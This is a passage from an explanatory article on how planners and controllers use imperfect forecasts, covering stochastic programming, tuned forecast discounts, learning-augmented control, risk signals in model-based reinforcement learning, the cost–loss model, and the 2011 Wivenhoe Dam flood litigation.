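The size of the errors is harder to compare, because Pasetsky and colleagues give the noise only as a multiple of the simulator's normal level. If that level matches the errors that Cadiou and colleagues measured, the crossover occurs at errors of roughly 10 to 11 metres per second in each direction. That is more than the balloons' average speed, so most real flights would be well within the range where the planner did better. If the normal level is only a third of the measured errors, a little over 1 metre per second, the crossover occurs at the errors that real balloons face every day. The simulator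 is open source, so anyone could calculate its normal noise in metres per second and see which case is closer.

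## Ways to use a forecast without trusting it fully

The balloon planner treated its wind estimate as certain, although the statistical method that produced the estimate also measured its uncertainty. Planners can allow for forecast errors in several ways, but each needs some information about the errors and can fail when that information is wrong.

### Planning over many possible futures

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a northern or a southern town, and a power company has one repair crew. The table shows how many hours the power will be out:

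| Where the crew waits | Storm hits the north | Storm hits the south | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| South | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Waiting halfway is the best plan on average, though it is not the best for either storm alone. A planner that treats one forecast as true would therefore never choose it, however long it searched.

*Stochastic programming* finds plans like this by optimising over several possible futures, or *scenarios*, at once. With $N$ equally likely scenarios, the planner solves

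$$\min_x \; \Big[\,c(x) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{y_i}\, C(x, y_i, w_i)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the present decision, $w_i$ is what happens in scenario $i$, and $y_i$ is the later response. The present decision has to be the same in every scenario, but the response can differ because the crew will know where the storm hit before setting off.

The planner needs the probability of each scenario. Waiting in the north becomes the best plan once the chance of a northern storm is above 70%. If the company believes the chance is 60% when it is really 90%, it will keep the crew halfway and average 5 hours instead of 3.

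Longer problems are harder because scenarios branch at every step. With ten possibilities per hour, a 24-hour plan has $10^{24}$ scenarios. *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (Powell and Ghadimi, 2022) criticises the usual shortcuts of using a small sample of scenarios and dividing the problem into only two stages. A two-stage planner assumes it will learn everything after its first decision, so it underestimates later costs. A small sample can leave out rare events. An event with a 1% probability is missing from 82% of samples of 20 scenarios.

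Sampling can also make a worse action look better by chance. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, avoid this by describing the next state with a normal distribution and the value of each state with a sum of bell-shaped curves. The average value then has an exact formula. For a single curve of height 1 and width $\ell$, centred on the predicted state, it is

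$$\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+s^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the prediction. If the valuable region is narrow, with $\ell = 1$ and $s = 3$, the average value is 0.32. A planner that used only the mean prediction would value the action at 1 and prefer it to a safe action worth 0.5.

Sharma and Precup report that their method stayed stable as observation noise increased, while planners that used samples or only the mean got worse. However, a single normal distribution can't represent every forecast. In the example of the two towns, the distribution would be centred halfway between them, where the storm never goes.

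A planner can also limit the probability of a bad result directly with a *chance constraint*:

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}[C(x,w)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{violation}) \le \delta$$

The ship's margin of $2.33s$ satisfies a constraint of this kind with $\delta = 1\%$. For the repair crew, suppose the chance of a northern storm is 90% and the company allows at most a 5% chance of an outage longer than 10 hours. The crew then has to wait halfway, which makes the average outage 2 hours longer than if it waited in the north.

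A chance constraint depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is the hardest part to estimate. It also ignores the size of a violation, so an 11-hour outage counts the same as an 11-day one. Planners often check the constraint on sampled scenarios, but a plan with a 3% chance of violation will get through 100 scenarios without a violation about 5% of the time. A planner that searches thousands of plans for the cheapest one that passes will tend to pick one that passed by luck, which is the optimiser's curse again. Testing the chosen plan on fresh scenarios would reveal many of these cases.

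### Tuning margins and discounts in a simulator

People often handle uncertainty more simply, by planning for a single forecast and adding a margin. A driver looks up the estimated travel time and leaves early. Grid operators plan with one forecast of wind and demand but keep spare generators ready. Powell and Ghadimi argue that researchers have wrongly dismissed such methods as rules of thumb. They call these methods *parametric cost function approximations*. The planner still optimises for one future, but with adjustable margins or discounts tuned to work well under uncertainty.

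Ghadimi and Powell (2022), in *Stochastic Search for a Parametric Cost Function Approximation*, apply this to a battery that stores wind and grid energy. An ordinary planner assumes that the wind energy it uses and stores at a future time $t'$ can be as much as the forecast, $f_{t,t'}$. Theirs replaces this limit with $b_{t'}(f_{t,t'}, \theta)$, where $\theta$ is a set of adjustable numbers. For example, the planner might count on 95% of the forecast for the next hour and 70% of the forecast for six hours later. The method works as follows:

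1. Choose the form of the adjustment, such as one discount for each number of hours ahead.
2. Simulate many days of operation. At each step, solve the planning problem with the adjusted forecast, carry out the first decision and update the forecast.
3. Repeat the simulation with slightly different discounts, and use the difference in total cost to decide which way to change them.
4. Continue until the cost stops falling, then use the tuned planner on the real system.

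The simulator has to produce realistic forecasts as well as realistic wind. Ghadimi and Powell use a model in which each update changes the forecast by a random amount:

$$f_{t+1,t'} = f_{t,t'} + \epsilon_{t+1,t'}$$

The standard deviation of $\epsilon$ is proportional to the forecast. If each hourly update has a standard deviation of about 5% of the forecast, the total error is about 10% four hours ahead and 20% sixteen hours ahead.

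Discounts can help even though the forecast in this model is already right on average, because the costs of error are uneven. Overestimating the wind may mean buying expensive energy or failing to meet demand, while underestimating it wastes some cheap energy.

Suppose a wind farm has to promise its output in advance. It pays 9 for each unit it falls short and 1 for each unit it can't use. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, it should promise 87% of the forecast, or 62% if the standard deviation is 30%. Tuning would find these discounts without a formula, and would still work in problems that have none.

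Tuning also captures the value of waiting. A stochastic program that keeps today's forecast fixed can't account for a better one arriving later, and including the forecast in the state would again create far too many states. In a simulation with updated forecasts, discounts that make the planner delay risky decisions will lead to lower costs.

Ghadimi and Powell report that their tuned planners outperformed one that used the raw forecast. A tuned planner is also no harder to run than an ordinary one, because the tuning happens beforehand.

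The main risk is that the simulator is wrong. If it uses errors of 10% when the real errors are 20%, the wind farm will fall short 26% of the time instead of the optimal 10%. Fixed discounts also can't allow for days when the weather is unusually hard to predict, unless someone includes that in the adjustment. And somebody has to choose the form of the adjustment, since tuning can't add a margin that the planner has no setting for.

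### Guarantees for untrusted predictions

A company that buys its predictions may have no reliable figures for how often they are wrong. Researchers who study *learning-augmented algorithms* look for guarantees that hold without such figures. They usually measure an algorithm by its *competitive ratio*, the worst-case ratio of its cost to the cost with perfect information.

Let $\mathrm{CR}(\varepsilon)$ be an algorithm's competitive ratio when the prediction error is $\varepsilon$. The algorithm is $\beta$-*consistent* if $\mathrm{CR}(0) \le \beta$, meaning the bound holds when the prediction is exactly right. It is $\gamma$-*robust* if $\mathrm{CR}(\varepsilon) \le \gamma$ for every $\varepsilon$, meaning the bound holds however wrong the prediction is.

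The adjustable controller that Li and colleagues designed in 2021 for linear systems with quadratic costs has a *trust parameter*, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1:

$$u_t = -Kx_t \;-\; \lambda\,(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top\sum_{\tau=t}^{T-1}(F^\top)^{\tau-t}P\,\hat w_\tau$$

The term $-Kx_t$ responds to the present state, and the remaining terms adjust the action for the predicted disturbances, $\hat w_\tau$, with weight $\lambda$. The matrices come from the system's dynamics and cost function. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives a certainty-equivalent planner, which treats the predictions as correct, while $\lambda = 0$ removes them from the calculation.

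Suppose a current pushes a boat by $w_t$ at each step, the engine moves it by $u_t$, and the cost is the square of its distance from the mooring plus the square of $u_t$. The formula becomes

$$u_t = -0.62\,\big[x_t + \lambda\,(\hat w_t + 0.38\,\hat w_{t+1} + 0.15\,\hat w_{t+2} + \dots)\big]$$

If the current always pushes the boat by 1, the table shows the long-run cost divided by the cost with perfect information:

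| Predicted push | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.65 | 3.62 |
| 0 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| −1 | 11.47 | 6.89 | 3.62 |
| −3 | 42.89 | 17.36 | 3.62 |

Half trust gives up some of the benefit of a correct prediction and more than halves the damage from a very bad one. But its cost still has no upper limit if the predictions can be arbitrarily extreme, so Li and colleagues assume a limit on their size. They prove that

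$$\mathrm{CR}(\varepsilon) \le 1 + 2\|H\|\min\left\{\frac{\lambda^2\varepsilon}{\mathrm{OPT}} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{C},\;\; \frac{1}{C}+\frac{\lambda^2\,\overline W}{\mathrm{OPT}}\right\}$$

Here OPT is the cost with perfect information, and $\|H\|$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the system. The error $\varepsilon$ is a sum of squares that gives more weight to errors with a larger effect on the actions, and $\overline W$ measures the size of the predictions in the same way. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero in the expression before the comma gives the consistency. The expression after the comma gives the robustness because it doesn't contain $\varepsilon$.

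An algorithm can score well on consistency and robustness and still be poor. Li and colleagues describe a controller that follows the predictions until their total error passes a small threshold and then ignores them for good. It is perfectly consistent, and over a long run it is almost as robust as any controller without predictions. However, it gains almost nothing from predictions that are slightly wrong, as nearly all real ones are. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) similarly warns that even an algorithm with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness may do badly when the error is small but not zero.

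### Learning the trust parameter

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on how good the predictions are, which the controller may not know. Li and colleagues therefore also propose a self-tuning version. At each step, it looks back at the disturbances so far and uses the $\lambda$ that would have given the lowest cost. If each disturbance affected only one step, this would be

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\sum_{s<t} w_s\,\hat w_s}{\sum_{s<t}\hat w_s^2}$$

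For example, if the predictions were 2, 2 and −1 and the actual disturbances were 1, 1.5 and −0.5, $\lambda$ would be $5.5/9$, or about 0.61. When the disturbances are independent and average zero, and the predictions are noisy readings of them, $\lambda$ approaches the best weight for that noise level, and nobody has to specify the noise level.

The bound for this version is

$$\mathrm{CR}(\varepsilon) \le 1 + 2\|H\|\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\mathrm{OPT}+C\varepsilon} + O\!\left(\frac{\big(\mu(w)+\mu(\hat w)\big)^2}{\mathrm{OPT}}\right)$$

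As the error grows, the fraction containing $\varepsilon$ never exceeds $1/C$. The last term measures how much the disturbances and predictions vary over time. It is small when they vary smoothly, but it can be so large when they vary erratically that the guarantee is of little use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight in the erratic case.

The controller can also be slow to adjust when predictions get worse. Suppose 100 predictions are correct, and then every prediction has the right size but the wrong sign. In the simplified formula, $\lambda$ is still about 0.5 after 33 wrong predictions and reaches zero only after 100. Giving recent errors more weight would speed up the adjustment but make the estimate noisier.

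Li and colleagues tested the self-tuning controller in simulations of a robot following a path, a charging station for electric cars and a pole balanced on a cart. In the robot and charging tests, they repeated each run with different random errors and reported the worst result. The controller did nearly as well as the best fixed $\lambda$ at each error level. It also worked on the cart and pole, a nonlinear system, although it planned with a linear model. Even the worst results in the robot and charging tests came from random errors, though, and a real forecaster's errors could be harder to learn from.

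*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems with limits on states and actions. The controller again learns how much to rely on its predictions while it runs. The guarantee requires standard assumptions about receding-horizon control, and Li proves that the guarantee is tight for linear systems with quadratic costs.

### Using predicted action values

Some learned policies also estimate the total future cost of each action, known as its *Q-value*. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses these estimates to decide how far to trust the policy. Its algorithm, PROP, combines an untrusted learned policy with a trusted one that has a known worst-case bound. At each step, PROP takes the action closest to the learned policy's choice that is within distance $R_t$ of the trusted policy's choice.

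If PROP receives only the recommended actions, it sets $R_t$ to a fixed fraction of the distance between the two choices. A larger fraction improves consistency but worsens robustness, and the paper proves that this version can't avoid the trade-off.

With Q-values, PROP can check the learned policy against what actually happens. Suppose the policy estimates that the remaining cost is 50. One step later, the system has incurred a cost of 4, and the new estimate is 52. The total is now 56, so the earlier estimate was 6 too low. This difference, $\delta_s$, is the *temporal-difference error*. PROP reduces $R_t$ as these errors add up:

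$$R_t = \Big[\,\eta_t - \frac{\beta}{L_Q}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\delta_s\Big]^+$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the distance between the two policies' choices, $\beta$ sets how quickly $R_t$ shrinks as the total error grows, and $L_Q$ limits how sharply the estimates can change between similar actions. The $+$ means negative values become zero. If $\eta_t$ is 3 and $\beta/L_Q$ is 0.1, a total error of 6 reduces $R_t$ to 2.4. A total error of 30 reduces it to zero, and PROP then follows the trusted policy exactly.

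For a suitable $\beta$, this version matches the best possible cost when the Q-values are exact. When they are wrong, its bound is the trusted policy's bound plus a term that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. This is better than any fixed fraction can achieve. But the trusted policy must be able to recover from earlier mistakes, because PROP detects bad advice only after acting on it. The guarantee is therefore of little use when an action cannot be undone, such as releasing water from a reservoir.

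### Training with forecast errors

Learning can also happen before deployment. In the tracking example with $s = 0.6$, a policy that receives both the noisy reading and the last position could learn the best weights for them, 0.5 and 0.4, from its results alone. The power-restoration policies learned to use imperfect forecasts in this way.

The policy would keep these weights if the forecast got worse. If the standard deviation of the forecast error doubled to 1.2, the policy's cost would be 0.45, compared with 0.36 if it ignored the forecast and 0.29 if it were retrained.

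A planner can also look only a few steps ahead and add a learned estimate of what the final state is worth, called a *terminal value*, as BOLA also does. If a battery planner has learned from experience that a stored unit of energy is usually worth 60, it will keep that unit when the current price is 50, even if its plan covers only three hours. The terminal value lets the planner account for the distant future without forecasting it. The estimate can still be wrong when prices behave differently from the past, and the planner may aim for final states whose value is overestimated.

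*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines planned and learned estimates with an adjustable weight. The controller relies mainly on its model at first and gradually relies more on the learned values as they improve. In simulated manipulation tasks with badly biased models, it performed about as well as a planner with the true model.

### Acting well with a wrong model

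Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to adjust a planner's objective, model and constraints. In *Practical Reinforcement Learning of Stabilizing Economic MPC*, Zanon, Gros and Bemporad (2019) argue for this because an accurate model is often hard to obtain. In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) state a theorem that receding-horizon control can, under mild conditions, reproduce the optimal action values exactly even with an inaccurate model.

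The boat with the unreliable engine shows how this is possible. A planner that assumes the engine is exact requests the full distance to the mooring, $x$. Now add a penalty of $0.25u^2$ to its cost, where $u$ is the request and 0.25 is the variance of the engine's response. It minimises

$$(x-u)^2 + 0.25u^2$$

and requests $0.8x$, which is the best request. The model is still wrong, but the new cost equals the true expected squared miss. Reinforcement learning could find the figure of 0.25 by trying different penalties and measuring the results.

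The general argument is similar. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest such cost in state $s$. Suppose the planner's model wrongly predicts that the next state will be $\hat f(s,a)$. If we set its immediate cost to $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(\hat f(s,a))$ and its terminal value to $V^*$, a one-step plan has a total cost of

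$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(\hat f(s,a)) + V^*(\hat f(s,a)) = Q^*(s,a)$$

The effect of the wrong prediction cancels out as long as these values are finite. But writing down this cost requires knowing $Q^*$, which is already the solution to the problem. The theorem therefore shows that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them. *MPC-based Reinforcement Learning for a Simplified Freight Mission of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2021) adds that the planner needs enough adjustable settings to represent the optimal policy.

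In *Performance-Driven Controller Tuning via Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a vehicle controller tuned only on its driving results performed almost as well as one that used the vehicle's true dynamics. Also rewarding accurate predictions improved the model's accuracy but hardly changed the driving. The researchers suggest that replanning at every step had already corrected most of the effect of the model's errors. *Learning-based MPC from Big Data Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise notes that the most accurate model doesn't always give the best control.

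A tuned planner may no longer predict accurately what will happen. The boat planner still predicts that requesting $0.8x$ will leave the boat exactly $0.2x$ from its mooring. An operator who used that prediction to check whether the boat would hit a nearby rock could be badly misled. The tuned settings are also specific to the conditions in training, so a more variable engine would need a larger penalty.

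### Is model uncertainty a good measure of risk?

All these methods need a useful estimate of the forecast's reliability, whether it comes from scenarios, a simulator or past errors. In model-based reinforcement learning, researchers often use the model's own uncertainty, which they commonly estimate by training several copies of the model and measuring how much their predictions differ. The planner then avoids plans for which the predictions differ widely.

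Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether this prevents collisions. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It measured distances with a 32-beam laser sensor. At each step, the planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and minimised the predicted distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term. Wang kept the model and planner the same and compared four risk terms on the same 200 scenarios:

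| Weight on the risk term | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The figures are the share of runs that ended in a collision. Penalising model uncertainty didn't reduce collisions, but every other risk term cut them by almost half or more.

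Wang's explanation is that uncertainty and danger occurred in different places. The models disagreed most in open areas with little training data. Moving obstacles were easy to predict once the robot had seen them, so the models were fairly confident near them. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06. All of the models passed a standard calibration test, so poor calibration doesn't seem to be the reason. Their uncertainty about the next state was reasonable, but it was a poor predictor of collisions.

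The evidence that the penalty made collisions more common is weaker. The increase from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 runs. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Comparing matching scenarios might be more conclusive, but Wang reports such a test only for model uncertainty against the learned collision predictor, where the difference is clear. Wang also describes uncertainty as "anti-correlated" with safety, but its overall correlation with closeness to obstacles was slightly positive.

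A larger limitation is that the planner's basic cost function had no term for obstacles, so with zero weight on uncertainty, the planner just headed for the goal. The experiment therefore tested whether uncertainty can replace information about where the hazards are. The ship's planner, by contrast, already has a forecast of the storm's edge and uses uncertainty to decide how far away to stay. Wang didn't test a planner that used the obstacles' positions and widened its margins when its predictions were uncertain.

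Wang also found that training one model on 400 runs instead of 25 cut its prediction error by a factor of 3.4 but reduced collisions only from 16% to 14%. The missing term may help explain this, because a planner with no penalty for obstacles can't make much use of better predictions about them.

The study is a single-author workshop paper. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in its path can cause a sudden, large loss, so the study doesn't show that model uncertainty is useless in general. Wang writes that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when everything is observable and the system changes smoothly.

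Wang recommends comparing any proposed risk signal with recorded outcomes before a planner uses it. One suitable measure is the probability that the signal is higher in a randomly chosen dangerous case than in a randomly chosen safe one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Model uncertainty scored 0.60, below Wang's suggested minimum of 0.65, while the learned collision predictor scored 0.97. That predictor needed about 50,000 recorded steps, including collisions. Such data is easy to collect in a simulator but much harder to get when accidents are rare or catastrophic.

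## When safety decisions should rely on a forecast

When someone should act on a prediction depends partly on what a precaution costs and how much damage it prevents, even if the predictor separates danger from safety very well, like the collision predictor in Wang's experiment. Meteorologists weigh these with the *cost–loss model*, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century.

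### The cost–loss model

Suppose a frost would cost a fruit grower $L$ in lost crops, and heating the orchard overnight prevents all of the damage at a cost of $C$. The grower pays for the heating whether or not the frost comes. If the probability of frost is $p$, leaving the heaters off costs $pL$ on average, so the grower should turn them on when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If heating costs 2 and a frost costs 100, the grower should heat the orchard whenever the chance of frost is above 2%.

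Many forecasts only give a yes or a no. Suppose frost comes on 10% of nights. The forecaster predicts 60% of the frosts (the *hit rate*) and wrongly predicts frost on 10% of the other nights (the *false-alarm rate*). Over 1,000 nights, a grower who obeys the forecast turns the heaters on 150 times, 90 of them unnecessarily, and is caught by 40 frosts. The table shows the average cost per night when each unprotected frost costs 100:

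| Cost of heating | Always heat | Never heat | Obey the forecast | Perfect forecast | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4.3 | 0.2 | −1.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 11.5 | 5 | −0.30 |

The *relative value* in the last column is the forecast's saving as a share of the saving from a perfect forecast. Both savings are measured against the cheaper of two fixed rules, always heating and never heating. With $\alpha = C/L$, a base rate of $o$, a hit rate of $H$ and a false-alarm rate of $F$, Richardson's formula is

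$$V = \frac{\min(\alpha,o) - F\alpha(1-o) + Ho(1-\alpha) - o}{\min(\alpha,o) - o\alpha}$$

The same forecast gives a grower half the value of a perfect one when heating costs 10, but does harm when heating costs 2 or 50. At 2, the 40 missed frosts cost far more than heating every night would, and at 50, the false alarms waste too much money.

The chance of frost is 40% (60 in 150) when the forecast predicts frost and 4.7% (40 in 850) when it doesn't. If $C/L$ is between these figures, the grower should follow the forecast. If $C/L$ is below 4.7%, the grower should heat the orchard whatever the forecast, so the forecast can't improve the decision. The value of −1.28 comes from leaving the orchard unheated in this case when the forecast is for no frost.

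As with the two traffic forecasters, the more accurate one isn't always more useful. A forecaster with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 50% is right on 54.5% of nights, compared with 87% for the first one. But by following this forecaster, the grower whose heating costs 2 would pay only 1.59 on average, while the grower whose heating costs 10 would pay 5.95, slightly more than before.

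A forecaster who gives probabilities can serve both growers, because each can apply their own threshold. Richardson compared a single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with probabilities from its *ensemble*, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. The forecasts were for more than 1 mm of rain, five days ahead. The single forecast had up to 40% of the value of a perfect one for users with a $C/L$ of about 0.3, and no value for users with a $C/L$ below 0.2 or above 0.6. The probabilities had more value for every user and were useful to a much wider range of them.

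Low values of $C/L$ seem to be common. Richardson cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. People making these decisions need a forecaster who very rarely misses the event, and overall accuracy can hide how often a forecaster misses it.

When a forecast's value is negative, ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* advises users to return to the best fixed rule. If protection is cheap, that rule is to protect every time. Ignoring the forecast and not protecting would be the worst choice in the table's first row.

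The model simplifies by assuming that the user cares only about average costs, that every outcome can be given a monetary value, and that protection always works. A forecast can also be less valuable in practice than it was in past records. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, warns that this happens when conditions change or when a user has chosen a threshold from too few cases.

### Releasing water before a storm

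A dam that stores drinking water and also controls floods is a harder case, because the precaution can itself do damage. The reservoir needs to be full to supply drinking water but empty to control floods. An operator who expects a storm can release water to make room, but cannot undo the release. If the storm falls downstream of the dam, the released water adds to the flood.

Some operators therefore respond only to rain that has already fallen, called *rain on the ground*. They measure rain and river levels, calculate how much water is on its way, and set releases to match. This rule keeps them from emptying a reservoir for a storm that misses, and from causing a flood that would not have happened naturally. But it gives them little time to make room for the water. If rain takes 15 hours to reach the reservoir, they have at most 15 hours.

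The alternative is *forecast-informed reservoir operations*, in which the operator uses rain forecasts to decide when to release water. The operator has reason to release water early when a storm is forecast, and can keep water during a dry forecast that a fixed rule would have released to leave room for a possible flood.

How much a better forecast helps depends on the dam. Before a storm, an operator can make room equal to the safe release rate multiplied by the warning time. A dam that can safely release 400 cubic metres per second makes about 35 million cubic metres of room per day. If a storm will bring 100 million, the operator needs almost three days' warning, and a forecast that is excellent one day ahead but poor after that allows time to make only about a third of the room needed. A one-day forecast could be enough if the dam had larger outlets or the river could carry more water.

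Whether to keep extra water in a reservoir depends on how reliably the forecaster warns of large storms, and hardly at all on how well the forecaster predicts ordinary rain. Suppose 10 million cubic metres of extra water is worth \$2 million by the end of winter, and releasing it safely takes 28 hours. A large storm that arrives with less warning than that would cause an extra \$40 million of damage. The operator should keep the water only if the chance of such a storm is below 5% for the whole winter. Since a typical winter has five large storms, the forecaster can fail to give 28 hours' warning for only about 1% of them.

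### The Wivenhoe Dam flood

In January 2011, engineers at Wivenhoe Dam in Australia had to decide how far to act on forecasts of very heavy rain. The dam is on the Brisbane River, upstream of Brisbane and Ipswich. About half of the river's catchment lies below the dam, so much of the rain reaches the cities without passing through it.

The dam's operating manual set the engineers' priorities, as described in the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). The reservoir stored drinking water up to a level of 67 metres, and the space above that was for floodwater. At first, the engineers could limit releases to keep rural bridges open. Protecting the cities took priority once they expected the level to pass 68.5 metres, and the safety of the dam took priority once they expected it to pass 74 metres, even if the releases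 flooded the cities. The manual treated flows of up to 4,000 cubic metres per second at Moggill, just upstream of Brisbane, as harmless.

The engineers opened the gates on the afternoon of 7 January. From 8 January until the night of 9 January, they held releases to between about 1,100 and 1,400 cubic metres per second, which kept two important bridges open. On the morning of 10 January, water was flowing into the reservoir at about 10,000 cubic metres per second. The reservoir level passed 74 metres on the morning of 11 January, and by that evening the engineers were releasing almost 7,500 cubic metres per second. The flow at Moggill peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres per second on 12 January. Between 39% and 51% of this peak came from the dam, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019).

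The engineers had rain forecasts for the next one, four and eight days. The table compares the four-day forecasts with the rain that fell above the dam. The right-hand column comes from adding the daily totals in the appeal judgment for three catchments and weighting them by area:

| Date of forecast | Rain forecast for the next four days | Rain that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | 50–100 mm | 67 mm |
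| 4 January | 75–150 mm | 87 mm |
| 5 January | 50–100 mm | 112 mm |
| 6 January | 50–125 mm | 229 mm |
| 7 January | 50–150 mm | 304 mm |
| 8 January | 100–300 mm | 335 mm |
| 9 January | 75–300 mm | 312 mm |

The forecasts were good at the start of the month and much too low just before the flood. Even the one-day forecast on 9 January predicted only 40 to 60 mm, and about 140 mm fell. The errors all had the same sign because they came from the same weather. The four-day periods also overlap, so the last four rows are closer to one large miss than four separate ones.

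The four-day forecast divided the map into squares of 2,500 square kilometres, larger than two of the three catchments above the dam, so it was a poor guide to whether rain would fall above or below the dam. It also gave a range without a probability, so nobody could compare it directly with a cost-loss ratio.

Estimating how much of the forecast rain would reach the reservoir added more uncertainty. From the four-day forecast at the start of 8 January, experts at the trial calculated inflows of between 468 million and 1,048 million cubic metres. They disagreed about how to read the forecast map and how much rain would soak into the ground. But even the lowest estimate was almost three times the 168 million cubic metres that one of them had calculated from rain that had already fallen.

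### What the courts decided

The owner of a flooded sporting goods shop sued on behalf of more than 6,000 people and businesses, arguing that the engineers should have released more water before the heaviest rain. The defendants were Seqwater, which owns the dam, and two other employers of the engineers, SunWater and the State of Queensland.

The Supreme Court found all three liable in 2019. It held that the manual required the engineers to use forecasts in choosing a strategy and guiding releases, and that they had failed to do so. It described their mistakes as systematic rather than as reasonable errors made under pressure.

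The trial judge also considered how far ahead the engineers should have looked. He decided that one day was too short to make good use of the dam's space, that the four-day forecasts were accurate enough that the engineers should have used them, and that the evidence for the eight-day forecasts was too weak to require their use. The same trade-off between foresight and error limits a planner's horizon.

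Seqwater won its appeal in 2021. The Court of Appeal agreed that the manual required engineers to take forecast rain into account, including the four-day forecasts, but ruled in Seqwater's favor for other reasons.

One question was how the engineers should have turned a forecast into a predicted water level. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring them to assume that the dam would release no water in the meantime. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading and noted that no witness had ever come across a flood system that worked that way.

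The same forecast can lead to different safety decisions depending on whether the calculation includes releases. On the evening of 7 January, the reservoir had room for about 790 million cubic metres before it reached 74 metres. An estimate that the trial judge accepted as reasonable put the inflow over the four days from midnight at 935 million. With no releases, the water would pass 74 metres, and the engineers should put the safety of the dam first. But releases of 1,300 cubic metres per second would remove about 450 million over the same four days, leaving room for about 300 million more.

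The Court of Appeal also applied a more lenient legal standard. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable for how it carries out its functions only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The plaintiff had no evidence of what other dam operators would have thought. The court said the engineers should have switched to protecting the cities before their meeting on the afternoon of 9 January, but it didn't consider the delay unreasonable enough to make Seqwater liable.

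The High Court of Australia's *Results of Applications Listed at Canberra* (2022) shows that the plaintiff's application for a further appeal failed. Lawyerly reports that SunWater and the State had already agreed to pay \$440 million to settle their share. That settlement still stands, according to *Wivenhoe Dam*, a timeline by Omni Bridgeway, which funded the case.

Seqwater's victory is weak support for ignoring forecasts. Neither court accepted that the engineers could rely only on rain that had already fallen, and the appeal court decided the case on what the plaintiff had to prove.

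### Was it safer to wait?

The engineers had good reasons for caution. Michael Manton, a meteorologist whose evidence the trial judge generally accepted, thought the forecasts were too unreliable to play a significant part in choosing strategies and releases, although he agreed that the engineers should have taken them into account. A large early release could also have made things worse. Water from the dam took about 16 hours to reach Moggill, and the engineers could not take it back if heavy rain fell downstream in the meantime. In one of the plaintiff's simulations, the dam was releasing water about five times as fast as it was flowing in by the end of 8 January. If the storm had moved away, that release would have sent a small flood down the river unnecessarily.

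Waiting also looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The Court of Appeal pointed out that for most of 7 to 9 January it wasn't clear that the cities would flood. They would have flooded even if the dam had released nothing, because the flow from the rest of the catchment peaked above 5,000 cubic metres per second. In two of the simulations the trial judge accepted, earlier releases lowered the peak flow at Moggill from 10,700 to about 8,300 cubic metres per second. That would have spared many properties, but hundreds or even thousands of others would still have flooded.

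The argument for acting earlier is that releasing water unnecessarily would have done much less harm than releasing it too late. The engineers could have released about 2,000 cubic metres per second on 8 and 9 January, which would have covered the two bridges without flooding the cities. If closing the bridges cost \$1 million and the extra room in the reservoir prevented \$50 million of damage in a severe flood (both figures are invented), the engineers should have released the water if the chance of a severe flood was above 2%. The forecasts gave no probability, but with 100 to 300 mm of rain predicted on ground that was already saturated, it is hard to argue that the chance was below 2%.

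The benefit would have been modest, though. Releasing an extra 700 cubic metres per second for 36 hours would have freed about 90 million cubic metres, or 11% of the space available on 7 January. The inflow at its peak would have filled the extra space in just over two hours. To lower the flood substantially, the engineers would have needed much larger releases, which would have been much riskier if the forecast was wrong.

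Relying on rain on the ground also means forecasting that no more rain will fall. The trial judge wrote that the engineers in effect assumed this for the land above the dam while allowing for more rain below it, so they would always tend to release too little. The Court of Appeal thought this went too far, since the engineers' emails and reports show that they did consider forecast inflows. On the morning of 9 January, one engineer estimated that between 500 million and 1,000 million cubic metres of water could reach the dam over the next three days. But releases stayed about the same until that night.

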